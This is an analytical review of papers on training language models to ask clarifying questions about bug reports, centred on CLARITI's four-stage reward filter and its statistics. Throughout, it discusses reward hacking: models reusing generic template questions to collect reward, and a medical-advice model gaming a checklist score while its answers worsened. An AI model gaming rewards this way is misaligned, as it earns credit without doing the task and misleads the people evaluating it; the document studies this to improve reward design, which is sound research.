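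When asked about stray spaces in PDF output, GPT-5 Nano requested the versions of several programs and a full account of how the user built the document. Vijayvargiya and colleagues similarly note that both questions could appear under any bug report about that kind of PDF rendering. The questions are still narrower than "Can you provide more details?", and the labelling model marked both as answerable.

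The same paper sorts questions by the kind of information they request. About half of GPT-5's questions asked for software versions or reproduction steps, the two areas that supplied CLARITI's templates. That share is only a rough guide to how many questions were generic, because a request for reproduction steps can be quite specific.

### A possible case that its authors didn't notice

Huang and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters to ask better questions, and their results may contain another instance of the failure. They used writing tasks from professionals in 25 fields. In every task, they hid the procedure for doing the work and the requirements for the finished document, but a simulated user knew both. A question earned a reward of 1 if the user would draw on any hidden sentence to answer it, and 0 otherwise.

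A model could earn nearly all of this reward without working out what a particular task lacks. Every task hides a procedure and a set of requirements, so a question about how to structure the work should almost always draw on a hidden sentence.

The published examples fit this pattern. For the mathematics lessons, the trained model produced one question about how to structure lesson plans that build on existing knowledge and suit different learning styles, and another about how to create a flexible framework that adapts to students' engagement. Neither question mentions mathematics, the children's age or anything in the assessment, so both would fit almost any lesson plan. The paper presents them as more targeted than the questions from GPT-4o and o3-mini, but they are at least as generic when judged by whether they would fit other inputs equally well.

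The average reward stayed near zero for about ten training steps, then rose sharply until step 35 and settled between roughly 0.7 and 0.8. A model could produce this curve either by learning to ask good questions or by finding one it could reuse.

Human ratings are also inconclusive. Three annotators compared 30 pairs of outputs and preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20% of the time. But their instructions were to favor questions that spark new ideas over questions that clarify surface details. That criterion suits brainstorming, and it gives broad questions an advantage.

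Training did improve the finished documents, raising their average score from 0.50 to 0.65. GPT-4o wrote each document using the answers the questioner had obtained, and a judge model checked it against the hidden requirements. If the trained model had settled on a few reusable questions, they were useful, at least for tasks that always hide the same two kinds of information. The two published questions are too few to show how much its questions varied between tasks. One could test this by giving the model many tasks and checking whether its questions still fit when swapped between them.

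## How does a four-stage filter try to block generic questions?

Huang and colleagues rewarded any question that drew on hidden information, so their model could reuse the same questions on every task. CLARITI's reward includes checks meant to prevent this. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe it in *Asking What Matters*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The policy writes a set of questions about a shortened bug report, and a judge model (Qwen3 32B) gives the set four scores between 0 and 1, in this order:

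1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer.
2. Diversity is the share that don't resemble other questions, in the same set or in earlier ones.
3. Answerability is the share that the complete report answers.
4. Task relevance is the average importance of the kinds of information requested.

The filter rejects any set that scores below 0.5 on non-redundancy or diversity. A set that survives both checks receives the mean of its four scores:

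r_final = ¼ (r_non-redundancy + r_diversity + r_answerability + r_relevance).

The main text mentions a threshold at every stage, but the paper gives values only for non-redundancy and diversity. The calculations below assume that answerability and relevance have no threshold.

### Why the reward leaves out the repair

Vijayvargiya and colleagues chose not to reward successful repairs, mainly because attempting them would take too much computation. Training uses eight sets of questions for each of 1,000 reports, so one pass through the data would take 8,000 repair attempts of up to 30 steps each, or as many as 240,000 steps. The filter needs at most six short calls to the judge per set, or 48,000 in all.

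Training on an easier task takes fewer resources. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent that could question a simulated user, and rewarded it for naming the functions that a repair would have to change. When this was the only reward, the agent got better at the task but no better at asking. The share of sessions that required little effort from the user went from 43.7% to 42.5%. With added rewards for asking easily answered questions and following the user's preferences, that share reached 75.6%, while the score for finding the right functions was almost the same (56.3, against 56.8 with the task reward alone). This fits the concern that task success is a poor measure of question quality.

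Sun and colleagues did not compare questions across reports, so their reward could not detect a template. When 33 people with programming experience tried the fully trained agent, some complained that it asked too many questions or generic ones.

### Non-redundancy

The first score is

r_non-redundancy = 1 − (redundant questions / total questions).

The judge works in two passes. It first tries to answer each question from the shortened report alone, replying "I don't know" where the information is missing. It then checks which of the questions it could answer are actually redundant. A question may survive this second pass if the report answers only part of it. For example, a request for a whole error trace may survive if the report includes only the last line.

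The non-redundancy check comes before answerability because the judge that scores answerability reads the complete report but not the shortened one, so it can't identify which facts the policy has already seen. The policy could get a perfect answerability score by asking for facts in the shortened report, such as "What exit code does the build return?" The check limits this strategy but doesn't eliminate it, because a set in which exactly half the questions are redundant still passes, and the redundant half then counts as answerable.

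Vague questions get through easily. Nothing in the shortened report answers "Can you provide more details?", so the question isn't redundant.

### Diversity

The second score has the same form:

r_diversity = 1 − (similar questions / total questions).

At this stage, the judge's prompt contains the current set of questions and the last two sets from a cache of the policy's earlier output. The judge counts how many current questions resemble a cached question or another question in the current set. The prompt omits both versions of the bug report and doesn't define "similar". Vijayvargiya and colleagues chose a judge over the usual method, which compares numerical representations of the sentences, because technical vocabulary can make that method rate different questions as similar or similar questions as different.

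The diversity check targets vague questions and reusable templates. It comes after the non-redundancy check because templates usually pass that check, and before the answerability check because many templates would do well on it. For example, most people who report a bug can answer "Which software version are you using?"

With only two earlier sets to compare, the check is weak against a rare template and strong against a common one. Suppose the cached sets concern other reports, and a fraction q of all sets contain a particular template. The chance that at least one of the two cached sets contains it is

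1 − (1 − q)².

This is 19% when q = 0.1, 75% when q = 0.5 and 99% when q = 0.9. The check can therefore stop a single question from dominating, but it would often fail to catch a model that rotates among enough templates.

### Which report do the cached questions concern?

The calculation assumed that the cached sets come from other bug reports, but the paper is unclear about this. The main text says they come from the same training batch, the appendix mentions different batches, and the caption of the figure showing the filter refers to questions that are similar across different issues. The check is clearly meant to compare sets from different reports. But the policy writes eight sets for every report, so whether the check did this depends on the order in which the sets entered the cache.

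Suppose the cache held the last two sets scored, and the program scored all eight sets for one report before moving on to the next. The first set would be compared with two sets about the previous report, and the second with one about the previous report and one about its own. The other six would be compared only with sets about their own report, so only 3 of every 16 comparisons would be between different reports. If the program instead took one set from each report in turn, all the comparisons would be between different reports, as long as the batch had at least three reports.

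Comparing question sets about different reports rewards the mutual information I(X;Q), which measures how much the questions depend on the report, whereas comparing sets about the same report would reward H(Q|X), the variety of questions that one report receives. A model that picks at random from a large stock of templates would pass a check within one report because its H(Q|X) is high, even though its I(X;Q) is zero, while a model that found the single best question for each report and asked it in all eight samples would fail.

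In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues call output "compressed reasoning" when it follows the input but hardly varies between samples for the same input. They prefer reasoning that is both varied and dependent on the input, but for clarifying questions the compressed pattern seems close to ideal. If a bug report lacks its error message, a model has little reason to ask for something else in half of its samples.

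Some developers do want variety within one input. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) encouraged a chatbot to explore by rewarding answers that differed in meaning from its other answers to the same prompt. When asked four times for one shop that sells leather wallets, the original model named Amazon every time. The trained model named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. Such variety is useful for brainstorming, but it doesn't show that the model would respond differently to another request. CLARITI's check would reward similar variety if its cache mostly held sets about the same report.

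Comparing questions across reports can also go wrong, because two reports can lack the same information. If three reports in a row omit the error message, asking for it is right each time, but the judge would count the later questions as similar. It can't make an exception because its input doesn't include the reports.

### Answerability

The third score is

r_answerability = answerable questions / total questions.

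It targets specific questions that the user can't answer, such as the one about the internal execution order of the middleware stack. The judge again works in two passes. It first reads the complete report and decides whether the person who filed it could answer each question. It responds to each with an answer or "I don't know", or with "Generic question" if the question is a request like "provide more details". In the second pass, it counts the questions that received real answers, which excludes those labelled generic.

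Without that label, a vague question might do very well, because a judge told only to answer from the complete report could reply to "Can you provide more details?" with any detail in it. In the earlier break-even calculation, the label lowers g, the chance that a vague question earns a reward.

Template questions that name a kind of information, such as "Which versions are you running?", don't receive the label, because they are specific and are answerable if the complete report contains that information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues placed the diversity check before this stage partly so that a model couldn't do well by asking questions that are answerable for almost any report.

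### Task relevance

For the last score, the judge sorts each of the N questions into one of six kinds of information, or marks it "irrelevant". Each kind has a weight w, and the score is the average:

r_relevance = (1/N) Σ w(category of question i).

The "irrelevant" class covers generic questions, off-topic questions and questions that mention things absent from the shortened report. The paper doesn't state a weight for this class, but zero is the natural choice. The stage comes last because a question about an important topic can still be redundant, repetitive or unanswerable, and this score would not detect those faults.

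The weights come from an analysis of 700 shortened reports. Vijayvargiya and colleagues recorded which kinds of information each report contained and trained statistical models to predict from this whether the coding agent would fix the bug. They then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how strongly each kind of information affected the predictions. They averaged the absolute sizes of these effects, so the results show how much each kind matters but not whether it helps or hurts. The error ranges overlap, and the researchers treat the ranking as indicative only.

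The paper gives two inconsistent sets of weights. The table shows the main-text weights rescaled so that error information has a weight of 1 in both sets.

| Kind of information | Weight in the appendix | Weight in the main text, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Implementation details | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Version or environment | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Expected behavior | 0.58 | 0.31 |
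| Reproduction steps | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| External references | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The reported relevance scores show that the researchers used the appendix weights, at least for evaluation. The scores were 0.576 for GPT-5 Nano, 0.580 for GPT-5 and 0.622 for CLARITI. Applying the appendix weights to each model's mix of questions gives about 0.56, 0.57 and 0.62, while the main-text weights give 0.16, 0.16 and 0.19 as printed, and 0.46, 0.48 and 0.55 after rescaling. However, only the main-text weights are proportional to the Shapley values, as the paper's description requires. If training also used the appendix weights, a question about expected behavior earned nearly twice the relevance reward that the Shapley analysis would justify.

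The reason given for this stage has a similar problem. Vijayvargiya and colleagues want to stop the model from asking mostly about whatever is most often missing. They write that 65% of severely underspecified reports lack expected behavior and 33% lack error information, but a table in the same paper swaps the two figures. If the table is right, the most common gap is also the most valuable to fill, so there is much less mismatch between the two to correct.

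### What each question is worth

A vague question can lose credit in three places: the diversity check, the "Generic question" label and the "irrelevant" class. To see how much it loses, it helps to break the reward down by question. For a set that passes both thresholds,

r_final = (1/4N) Σ (n_i + d_i + a_i + w_i),

where n, d and a are 1 if question i is non-redundant, dissimilar and answerable, and 0 otherwise. Each question thus earns up to 4 points, and the reward is the average number of points divided by 4. The table applies this to questions about the middleware report, assuming that the complete report contains the error message and the software versions.

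| Question | Non-redundant | Dissimilar | Answerable | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More details? (similar to a cached question) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| More details? (nothing similar cached) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Which software versions? (similar to a cached question) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.59 | 2.59 |
| Internal order of the middleware stack? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 2.60 |
| Which exit code? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
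| Which error message just before the build stops? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The vaguest question ranks last even if it is new, so the three safeguards work together as intended. But a set containing only "Can you provide more details?" would still get a reward of 0.5 if the judge found nothing similar in the cache, because it would score full marks for non-redundancy and diversity.

The safeguards are much less effective against question templates that name a kind of information. A repeated question about versions avoids both the "Generic question" label and the "irrelevant" class, so only the diversity check can catch it. It earns almost as many points as a new, specific question that the user can't answer. One such question in a set of three doesn't trigger rejection, because the diversity score is still 0.67.

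A template question can even score higher than a new one, as long as enough of the other questions are new. Suppose the policy has room for one more question. A request for the full error message is certain to be answerable, but the judge will flag it as similar, so it scores 3 points. A new question about reproduction steps has a 40% chance of being answerable. It scores 2 points for being non-redundant and dissimilar, plus an average of 0.4 for answerability and 0.42 for relevance, for a total of 2.82.

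Because the reward is an average over questions, it also favors short sets. A single perfect question about the error earns 1.0. Adding a perfect question about versions, worth 3.59 points, lowers the reward to 0.95, although the agent would learn more. This may partly explain why CLARITI asked fewer questions than GPT-5. The formulas are undefined for an empty set because they would divide by zero. The policy's instructions allow it to ask nothing, since they tell it to generate questions "if any", but the paper doesn't state what reward it received for doing so.

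### A stock set and a specific set

Consider a model that asks the same three questions about every bug:

- What is the full error message?
- Which versions of the software are you running?
- Can you share a minimal script that reproduces the problem?

Suppose the complete version of the middleware report contains the error message and the versions but no script. Two of the three questions can then be answered, so answerability is 2/3. None of the questions is redundant, so non-redundancy is 1. The questions fall under error information, version and reproduction steps, so relevance is (1.0 + 0.59 + 0.42)/3 = 0.67.

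A second model generates questions about the same kinds of information but ties each one to the report. Its questions are what the log prints after the new middleware loads, which release of the middleware package the user installed, and whether the build still fails without it. Suppose the complete report again contains the answers to the first two.

| Set | Diversity | Mean of the other three scores | Reward with the diversity check |
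|---|---|---|---|
| Stock questions, similar to cached ones | 0 | 0.78 | 0 or 0.25 |
| Stock questions, nothing similar cached | 1 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Specific questions | 1 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Without the diversity check, the two models get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the specific questions. In practice it would often favor the stock ones, because the complete report is less likely to answer specific questions. If the report answers only one of the three specific questions, that set earns 0.67 without the check, while the stock set earns 0.78. With the check, the specific set earns 0.75 and the repeated stock set earns at most 0.25.

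The result depends on how the judge assesses similarity. The stock question about the error message and the specific question about the log ask for nearly the same information, so a judge that compares the information requested might flag both, while one that compares wording might flag neither. Vijayvargiya and colleagues intended the check to push the model toward questions that mention concrete details from the report, such as file names, function names and error types. A model could do that by adding a noun from the report to a stock question ("What is the full error message from the middleware build?"), and the judge's instructions don't rule this out.

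### What a rejected set keeps

The paper describes rejection in two ways, so the repeated stock set has two possible rewards. In the main text, a set that fails a check receives zero reward. In the appendix, it receives zero in the subsequent stages, which suggests that it keeps its scores from earlier stages. The stock set scores 1 for non-redundancy and 0 for diversity, so its reward under the appendix's version is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25.

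Suppose four of the eight question sets for a report are the repeated stock set and the other four are the specific set, which scores 0.83. If rejection reduces the whole reward to zero, the mean is 0.42 and the advantages are ±0.42. If a rejected set keeps its earlier scores, the mean is 0.54 and the advantages shrink to ±0.29. Training would still favor the specific questions, but about 30% less strongly. These figures assume that the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, as the paper's phrase "mean baseline" suggests. If training also divided by the group's standard deviation, the advantages would be ±1 in both cases.

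The choice matters more when nearly every set fails, as happened with redundant questions early in CLARITI's training. If 80% of sets fail, there is a 17% chance that all eight in a group do. If they all receive zero, their advantages are also zero, and the model learns nothing from that report about asking better questions. If they keep their non-redundancy scores, a set with 60% redundant questions earns 0.1 and a fully redundant set earns 0, so the model can still learn to ask fewer redundant questions. The stricter version, which gives failed sets zero, may therefore suppress templates better but make it harder for the model to improve early in training.

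### A gate followed by an average

Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that simple reward hacking becomes less effective because the four scores conflict and count equally, but the points per question suggest otherwise for sets that have passed both thresholds. The reward for those sets is a plain average, so a high score on an easy criterion makes up for a low score on a hard one. This is why the redundant question about the exit code earns more than the unanswerable question about the middleware. Only the rejection threshold keeps a model from asking mostly redundant questions.

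*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much harm such averaging can do in medical advice. It describes models trained with a weighted sum of checklist items as the reward. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral was clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to collect points for easy additions while neglecting or burying the main decision. The researchers then grouped the same items so that a group counted only if all its items held, which reduced the incentive to satisfy the easy items alone. This recovered about a third of the loss.

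CLARITI's thresholds have a similar effect on sets that fall below 0.5, but not on those above. Multiplying its four scores would extend the effect to all sets. For example, a new but vague question asked alone would earn 0 instead of 0.5. Li and colleagues multiplied their diversity and quality scores for the chatbot, partly because a simple sum can lead a model to favor one score over the other.

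Another option is to let the early checks take reward away but never add any. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used this design for image generators in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, with detectors for known tricks such as adding unrequested garbled text. If a detector found a trick, the image lost any positive reward from a model of human preferences, but passing the detectors earned nothing extra. They reasoned that the generators would exploit a reward for passing. In CLARITI's reward, by contrast, the non-redundancy and diversity checks supply up to half the total.

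If the two checks only rejected sets and gave no credit for passing, and the reward were the mean of answerability and relevance, the new but vague question would again earn 0. The specific set would earn 0.67, and so would the stock set whenever the cache held nothing similar. Early in training, though, a model that can't yet find answerable questions would earn little for avoiding redundancy and repetition, which are easier to learn. The experiments in which Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed parts of the reward concern answerability and relevance, so they don't show whether credit for passing the early checks helped or hurt CLARITI.

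## Did the four-stage filter work?

A coding agent fixed about as many bugs with CLARITI's questions as with GPT-5's, and CLARITI asked 41% fewer. There is much less evidence that the filter made the questions less generic, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues never measured genericness and did not report a run without the diversity check.

### The experiment

CLARITI began as Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It went through supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 pairs of shortened reports and questions, then reinforcement learning on 1,000 other reports, with the larger Qwen3 32B as the judge.

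Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this by giving a coding agent 250 shortened bug reports, along with the answers to one round of questions. A simulated user took the answers from the complete reports. Only the questioner changed between conditions, so differences in the number of bugs fixed should come from the questions. The bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects, with automated tests that check each repair. The training reports came from other projects, and a different language model had shortened them, so CLARITI couldn't do well just by remembering a project or learning how one model tends to cut reports. GPT-5 replaced Qwen3 32B as the judge of the questions.

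| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Out of 250 | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 56 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 74 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 89 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 92 | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 104 | 0 |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues write that CLARITI recovers 88% of the performance with complete reports (36.8 divided by 41.6). By that measure, asking nothing already recovers 54%. A more informative measure is the share of lost fixes that the questions recovered. The agent fixed 48 fewer bugs with the shortened reports than with the complete ones. CLARITI's questions recovered 36 of those fixes, or 75%, and GPT-5's recovered 33.

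The absolute numbers depend heavily on the coding agent, which fixed only 41.6% of the bugs even when the reports had nothing missing. *Ask or Assume* gives a success rate of 69.4% for a system that uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asks its own questions, but it used a different set of shortened reports from SWE-bench Verified, so the results don't show which system asks better questions.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning models have probably seen some of its bugs or repairs in training. An agent that remembers a repair doesn't need the user's answers, so contamination would tend to shrink the differences between questioners. Contamination doesn't obviously explain CLARITI's result, since every questioner worked with the same agent.

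### How much of this could be chance?

The abstract of *Asking What Matters* claims that CLARITI "matches" GPT-5's success rate. The gap between them is three bugs. A success rate of p measured on n reports has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is about 3.0 percentage points for either questioner. If the two results were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 4.3 points, so the 95% interval would run from CLARITI being 7 points worse to its being nearly 10 points better. The results are compatible with equal performance, but also with a sizeable difference in either direction.

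Both questioners worked on the same 250 reports, so a paired comparison, report by report, would be more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing paired differences with their standard errors, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller if they combine pairing with averaging over repeated attempts. But pairing alone can't make a gap of three bugs statistically significant. Even if the agent had fixed the same bugs with CLARITI's questions as with GPT-5's, plus three more, a standard two-sided sign test would give p = 0.25.

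An agent's score also varies by chance from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on all 500 SWE-bench Verified bugs. Depending on the agent, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Two agents with success rates near CLARITI's (34.4% and 34.9%) had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. With 250 bugs instead of 500, the standard deviation would be about 2.1 points for a single run and about 3.0 for the difference between two runs.

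The results for CLARITI look like single runs, because all five percentages in the table are multiples of 0.4, the share that one bug contributes. Averages over several runs would usually fall between those multiples. For single runs, a reasonable standard error for the gap between any two questioners is 3 to 4 points. CLARITI's advantage of 14.4 points over asking nothing and GPT-5's advantage of 13.2 are both far too large to be noise.

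The error may be somewhat larger than these calculations imply. The instructions for shortening the reports allow several versions of the same bug, each with different details removed. If the 250 test reports include such versions, they provide less information than reports of 250 separate bugs would.

The difference in the number of questions, 3.0 against 5.1, is much harder to attribute to chance. But GPT-5 received only a brief instruction to ask "a limited number of targeted clarification questions", while CLARITI's reward included a ranking of which information matters. GPT-5 might have done as well with three questions if its instructions had set that limit and included the ranking. The paper doesn't report testing this.

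### What happened when parts of the reward were missing

The ablations compare the full system with the fine-tuned model, which had no reinforcement learning, and with two versions whose reward lacked one stage. The table adds an estimate of how many answerable questions each model asked per report, which is the average number of questions multiplied by the answerable share.

| Questioner | Questions per report | Answerable share | Answerable questions per report | Relevance | Bugs fixed |
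|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1.5 | 38.2% | 0.57 | 0.583 | 24.2% |
| No answerability stage | 2.5 | 34.1% | 0.85 | 0.613 | 24.4% |
| No relevance stage | 2.2 | 39.0% | 0.86 | 0.596 | 32.0% |
| All four stages | 3.0 | 37.3% | 1.12 | 0.622 | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 33.9% | 1.76 | 0.576 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 36.9% | 1.88 | 0.580 | 35.6% |

Reinforcement learning with the full reward raised the fine-tuned model's success rate by 12.6 points, much more than noise would explain. A larger share of the fine-tuned model's questions were answerable, but CLARITI asked twice as many questions and so got about twice as many answers, which explains most of the discrepancy. The gain may therefore come partly from asking more questions rather than better ones. A fairer test would have held the number of questions fixed.

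The filter may have encouraged longer sets, because it rejects a set whose only question is bad but doesn't reject a set of three for one bad question. This would counteract the advantage that short sets get from averaging.

Without the answerability stage, the agent fixed 61 bugs, 31 fewer than with the full reward and only five more than with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions actively harm the agent by cluttering its input. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. The version without the stage asked about 1.6 unanswerable questions per report, compared with about 1.9 for the full CLARITI and about 3.2 for GPT-5. If unanswerable questions caused the harm, GPT-5's should have caused the most. The agent also did no worse than it did with no questions.

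The two ablated versions asked almost the same number of answerable questions, and their relevance scores were close. Yet the agent fixed 19 more bugs with the version that kept the answerability stage. Some of that gap may be due to chance, but if it's real, the published scores don't measure something important about the questions.

One possible explanation is that the questions became more generic, since removing the answerability stage also removed the judge's "Generic question" label. However, the version without that stage scored nearly as high on relevance as CLARITI, so it probably didn't start asking the vaguest questions, which should count as irrelevant. It could still have relied on stock requests for an error message or a version number, which the relevance score doesn't penalize.

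The evidence for the relevance stage is weaker. Without it, the agent fixed 12 fewer bugs, a gap of 4.8 points, which is between one and two standard errors. The version without it also asked fewer questions. Comparing results bug by bug could strengthen the evidence, but only if the agent fixed fewer than about ten bugs with this version that it failed to fix with the full one. The noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured suggests that two runs of the same system on 250 bugs would each fix nearly 30 that the other did not.

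Vijayvargiya and colleagues write that without this stage, questions cluster around external references and expected behavior. They don't publish the ablated model's mix of questions, but it must have asked a fair number about other things, because its relevance score was 0.596. Under the weights that match the reported scores, a model that asked only about those two kinds of information would score at most 0.58.

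The argument for the relevance stage also assumes that error information is seldom missing, which the paper's swapped figures leave in doubt. The full system's mix of questions supports part of the argument. About 26.4% of CLARITI's questions were about error information, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5 and 6.0% for GPT-5 Nano. That is about 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 questions per report, so CLARITI asked about errors more often even though it asked fewer questions overall. This plausibly explains how it kept up with GPT-5. Without the same figures for the fine-tuned model, it's hard to know how much of the emphasis on errors came from the reward.

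The paper also gives only one result for each version in the ablations, and retraining the same version with a different random seed could produce a better or worse questioner. Rerunning the coding agent wouldn't reveal this variation.

### The missing test of the diversity check

Neither ablation removed the non-redundancy or diversity stage, so the closest evidence of their effects is a set of curves showing how each stage's score changed during training. Non-redundancy improved first, then diversity, and finally answerability and relevance. The researchers interpret this order as a sign that the filter works as a curriculum, in which the model learns simple requirements before harder ones.

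The filter could produce much of this order by itself. A set that fails the first check, for non-redundancy, gets zero for every later stage. If the diversity curve averages over all sets, including rejected ones, it will rise whenever more sets pass that check, even if the questions become no more diverse. For example, if passing sets have an average diversity score of 0.8 throughout training, the curve will rise from 0.16 when 20% of sets pass to 0.72 when 90% pass.

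Even a real rise would show only that the policy had learned to pass the check. A model could do that by rotating among many templates or adding a noun from the report to each.

The average reward rose from about 0.2 to about 0.6 during training, which doesn't suggest that repetition had disappeared. A set with full marks for non-redundancy and diversity, and with CLARITI's test scores for answerability and relevance, would earn 0.75. If the training and test judges scored similarly, the 0.15 shortfall must come from questions that the training judge still considered redundant or similar, or from sets it rejected outright. With no rejections, the non-redundancy and diversity scores would have averaged about 0.70. This is a rough estimate because it combines training scores with test scores.

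The test results give only indirect evidence of how often CLARITI asked the vaguest questions. Its published shares for the six kinds of information add up to 96.6%, whereas GPT-5's add up to 100% and GPT-5 Nano's to 99.9%. The remaining 3.4% probably went into the "irrelevant" class, where the vaguest requests belong. If so, at most about one in 30 of CLARITI's questions was of the "Can you provide more details?" type. This suggests that CLARITI avoided the crudest form of collapse, but the filter may have contributed little, because the GPT models asked practically no such questions without any filter. Requests for versions or reproduction steps fall into the other classes, so the 3.4% doesn't measure how often CLARITI used those templates.

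### Questions about stray spaces and unpadded years

To show that CLARITI adapts to each report, Vijayvargiya and colleagues compare the models' questions on the report about stray spaces in PDF output, which concerned Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. In the paper's abridged wording, CLARITI asked for:

- screenshots showing correct and incorrect output
- a reproducible example with Python role highlighting (the feature that colors the inline code)
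- the relevant software versions

The researchers say these questions refer directly to the symptom and the component involved, and they credit the diversity reward for this. Only the second question includes anything specific to the report. The other two would fit almost any bug that affects how a page looks.

Sphinx's standard bug form on GitHub already has fields for most of this information, including steps to reproduce the bug, screenshots and details of the user's system. A form that one user completed on GitHub (2022) also has separate fields for the Python and Sphinx versions. That user was reporting a different problem, wrong colors in long lines of code. CLARITI's first and third questions would suit that report unchanged, and the second would need only a different feature name.

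The form may also help explain why the labelling model marked all three questions answerable. If a project asks everyone for screenshots, steps and versions, a complete report is likely to contain them, so a model could earn a high answerability score by learning what bug forms usually request.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues' analysis of answerable questions supports the same conclusion. They used a language model to propose features that distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, then measured how strongly each feature did so. The strongest was a request for evidence that the user can copy and paste, such as error traces, logs or minimal code. A request for a minimal reproducible example was also among the top four. Both requests fit nearly any bug report. The paper illustrates another group of features, called "Demand Specificity", with the question "Which Python version?" It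 requests an exact value, but it would suit any report about Python software. Rewarding answerability therefore probably pushes the model toward templates, which the diversity check has to counteract.

GPT-5's questions about the stray spaces were more specific to the report. It asked how the user had defined the highlighting role, and whether the intermediate file contained actual spaces or spacing that the typesetting program had inserted. The second question was so specific that the labelling model marked it unanswerable, and many users would indeed struggle to answer it.

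CLARITI's questions were more closely tied to the problem in a report about Django, a framework for building websites. Django failed to pad short years with zeros. CLARITI asked about the inconsistency between the padded years the user expected and the unpadded ones they got, and about which of two named components the bug affected. Neither question would make sense for the Sphinx report, so CLARITI did not ask the same things every time. But the two examples contain only five of the roughly 750 questions it asked in the test, and the researchers chose them as illustrations.

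### When CLARITI asked nothing

The third published example concerns Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. CLARITI asked no questions, while GPT-5's questions were all unanswerable and GPT-5 Nano's were mostly redundant. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call CLARITI's silence strategic abstention. They suggest it emerged because the filter penalizes poor questions, so a model with nothing good to ask does better by asking nothing.

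That explanation depends on the reward for an empty set, which the paper doesn't state. The filter's scores never fall below zero. If an empty set received zero, a model could not earn more by asking no questions than by asking bad ones, and it would earn less whenever the bad questions got partial credit. Asking no questions could earn more only if the program gave empty sets a positive score.

It could also be left over from fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model asked only 1.5 questions per report on average, so it may sometimes have asked none. Reinforcement learning then doubled that average, whereas a filter that mainly taught restraint would probably have lowered it. Figures for how often each version asked nothing would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper discusses only this case.

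By staying silent, CLARITI spared the user some useless questions, but that wasn't necessarily the right choice. The researchers had deliberately removed information from the report, so there was something to ask about, and CLARITI recovered none of it. They acknowledge that CLARITI struggles with gaps that only a deep understanding of the code reveals, and that GPT-5 is better at connecting symptoms to the underlying implementation. The chart bug may have been such a case, since GPT-5's questions were about the internal limits that Matplotlib calculates for a chart's axes. A model that can't find the gap can only ask a stock question or stay silent, and the answerable share doesn't show whether a silent model had nothing useful to ask or failed to notice what was missing.

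## What other defences have been tried?

CLARITI's diversity check penalizes a question for resembling the model's other questions. Researchers have also tried changing the simulated user, the reward, the way a model forms its questions and the examples it learns from. Most of these methods work on one request at a time, so they do little to stop a model from asking every user the same question.

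### A simulated user who volunteers nothing

After their model settled on vague questions, Deng and colleagues rewrote the simulated user's instructions. The new, strict user answers a vague question with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the model to be more specific. It gives information only if the question is specific and directly relevant to the current step of the task. If the model outputs its prompt's placeholder text instead of a question, the user replies "Who are you talking to?", presumably because the model had sometimes done this.

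A model that asks "Anything else?" therefore learns nothing from the answer and earns about as much as if it had stayed silent.

The strict user is unrealistic in that it answers "No, that's all" even when it hasn't given a detail the task requires, whereas a real customer might well mention it.

The instructions also let the simulated user decide what counts as vague. "Which payment method would you like to use?" is specific, so the strict user will answer it, but it applies to nearly every exchange or refund. A model could ask every customer this and collect the reward whenever the payment method was missing.

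In VagueBench, Zhang and colleagues left less to the simulated user's judgment. The user works from a table that lists each hidden piece of information, the topics that count as asking for it, and a short reply. In one example, the user has typed only "Palo Alto Japanese food" but wants a restaurant near University Avenue for a business dinner, at about $120 per person, preferably with a private room. If the model asks about the budget, the user reveals only the budget. A question that matches no entry, such as "Can you tell me more?", gets a deflection such as "you decide for me". Asking about the same detail again earns nothing.

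However, some stock questions do match a table entry. The example table has an entry for the user's goal, and asking "what you want" or "what kind of help" is enough to release it. If the other tables have similar entries, "What would you like me to do?" would work on almost any query with a hidden goal. About 69% of the complete queries have only one goal, so in the versions that obscure the goal but keep the details, this question would usually recover everything missing, at a rate of 1 piece per turn. The best model that Zhang and colleagues trained recovered 0.76 pieces per turn on those versions. They don't report testing a fixed question as a baseline.

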